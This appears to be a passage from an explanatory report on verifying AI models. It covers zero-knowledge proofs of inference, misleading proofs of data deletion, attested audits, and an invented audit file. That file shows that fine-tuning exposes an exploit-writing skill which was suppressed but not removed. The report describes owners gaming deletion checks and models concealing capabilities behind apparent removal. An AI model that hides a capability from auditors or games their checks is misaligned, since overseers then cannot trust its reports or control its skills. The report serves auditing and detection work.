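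These proofs are becoming practical for spot checks. In tests reported by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026) compares newer systems by the time needed per parameter and token. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters:

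| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? | Time for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | Yes | 16 minutes |
| *Sable* | 0.48–0.75 | No | 15–24 seconds |
| FlashProve | 0.56 (active parameters only) | Yes | 18 seconds |

The systems ran on different chips and prove slightly different things, so the ranking is only approximate. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster check, in which the owner reveals the values along a path through the network. This check takes the auditor about 12 milliseconds, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about how different models behave rather than on cryptography.

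Proving a whole training run takes far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, depending on the model's size, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* trained each of its models on 550 billion tokens, about a billion times as many as one challenge covers. At one minute per challenge, a single machine would need about 2,000 years to cover them all, so for now an auditor of a large training run can only check samples.

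### How a proof of deletion can mislead

Even if an owner validly proves that it retrained on a list of approved data, forged batches could still carry the influence of the deleted examples. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore combines a zero-knowledge proof of retraining with defences against two known kinds of forging. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) warns more broadly that a dishonest owner, who controls the training process, can alter logs or fine-tune the final model until it passes the auditor's checks.

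A 2026 method shows how little some evidence of deletion can mean. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want owners to be able to show users that a deletion took place. They score each text by how much less likely the unlearned model finds it than the original model does:

G = average over tokens of [log p(original) − log p(unlearned)]

High G scores on the deleted data and low ones on the rest count as evidence of deletion. Three of the eleven unlearning methods tested mostly failed to produce this pattern, so the paper adds a stage that trains the model to produce it. This stage raises G to at least 6 on the deleted data, which makes a typical token at least about 400 times less likely.

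The system then drafts each reply to users with the original model, from which nothing has been deleted. It computes G for the draft, and if the score is too high, it rejects the draft and tries again without the offending words. This filters well, but the evidence shows only that the owner has a second model that assigns the deleted text a low probability. The original stays on the server, and anyone who steals it gets the deleted data too. Tiwary and colleagues describe all this openly and regard it as progress that owners can build evidence of deletion by design. But an auditor should not accept a score that the owner both computed and trained for. Attestation would help, since a list of everything the server loads would include the original model.

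### Who gets this access

Anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights, but the training records usually stay with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute built the models for its blind game from open ones made by Meta and Mistral.

The owner of a closed model decides who can see its weights and records, and governments have the strongest claim to access. The same institute tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards by trying to get past them, which requires only queries. The US Department of Defense runs Claude on its own classified systems and tests each version before using it. Neither arrangement, as described, gives the government the training records needed to check where a limit came from.

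Evaluators under contract have the access their contract allows, and the blind game suggests that they should ask first for permission to fine-tune. In that game, fine-tuning revealed more than anything the blue team could see inside the models. An owner can keep the weights private by training the model on the evaluator's demonstrations and returning the scores, but the evaluator then has to trust the owner to do so honestly.

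*Attestable Audits* (2025) reduces the need for that trust by running the evaluator's tests on the owner's model inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware certifies which model got which score. The owner can later prove, for instance after an accident, that the model in use was the one that passed. The prototype ran slowly on ordinary processors and needed a compressed model. The paper estimates that a version on suitable graphics processors would be perhaps five times slower than an unprotected test, which is acceptable for an occasional audit.

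### An audit file for one removed capability

Suppose the owner of the coding agent says that version 7 can't write exploits, and gives an auditor permission to fine-tune it and read the logs. The file might look like this, with invented results:

| Entry | What the auditor records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | After fine-tuning on up to 1,000 demonstrations, version 7 writes exploits no better than a model that never saw any | – |
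| Identity | Fingerprint of the tested weights, compared with an attestation from the live servers | Match |
| Reference | A model of the same size, trained without any exploit write-ups; the auditor repeated 1% of the logged steps | Errors no larger than honest ones |
| Plain requests | 300 new exploit tasks | Version 7: 8%; reference: 9% |
| One demonstration | The same tasks | Version 7: 31%; reference: 10% |
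| 1,000 demonstrations | The same tasks | Version 7: 74%; reference: 35% |
| Retained tasks | 1,100 repair tasks, with an allowed loss of 5 points | 81% before removal, 80% after |
| Undeclared changes | 40 kinds of task chosen in advance, each with one demonstration | No unexplained gain above 10 points |

The claim fails because of the fine-tuning results. Version 7 does as badly as the reference when people simply ask for exploits, but one demonstration more than triples its score. The owner has suppressed the skill without removing it. That may be acceptable if the weights stay on the owner's servers and customers can't fine-tune the model, so the auditor could approve a narrower claim about plain requests. The auditor would have to test jailbreaks before approving any claim about them.

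The entry on undeclared changes lists the 40 kinds of task, so that a later auditor can try others. The file applies only to the weights with that fingerprint. The owner needs a new file after the next round of training, even if that training is unrelated to security.

An auditor could apply the same approach to the limit on kernel optimisation that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2, fine-tuning it and a reference model, Opus 5.5, on the same kernel demonstrations. If Fable 5.2 became much better at the task than Opus 5.5 after only a few demonstrations, Anthropic's training had probably hidden its greater skill rather than removed it. But Fable 5.2 may also learn faster in general, so the auditor would have to teach both models an unrelated skill and check whether Fable 5.2's lead was larger on kernels than on that skill.
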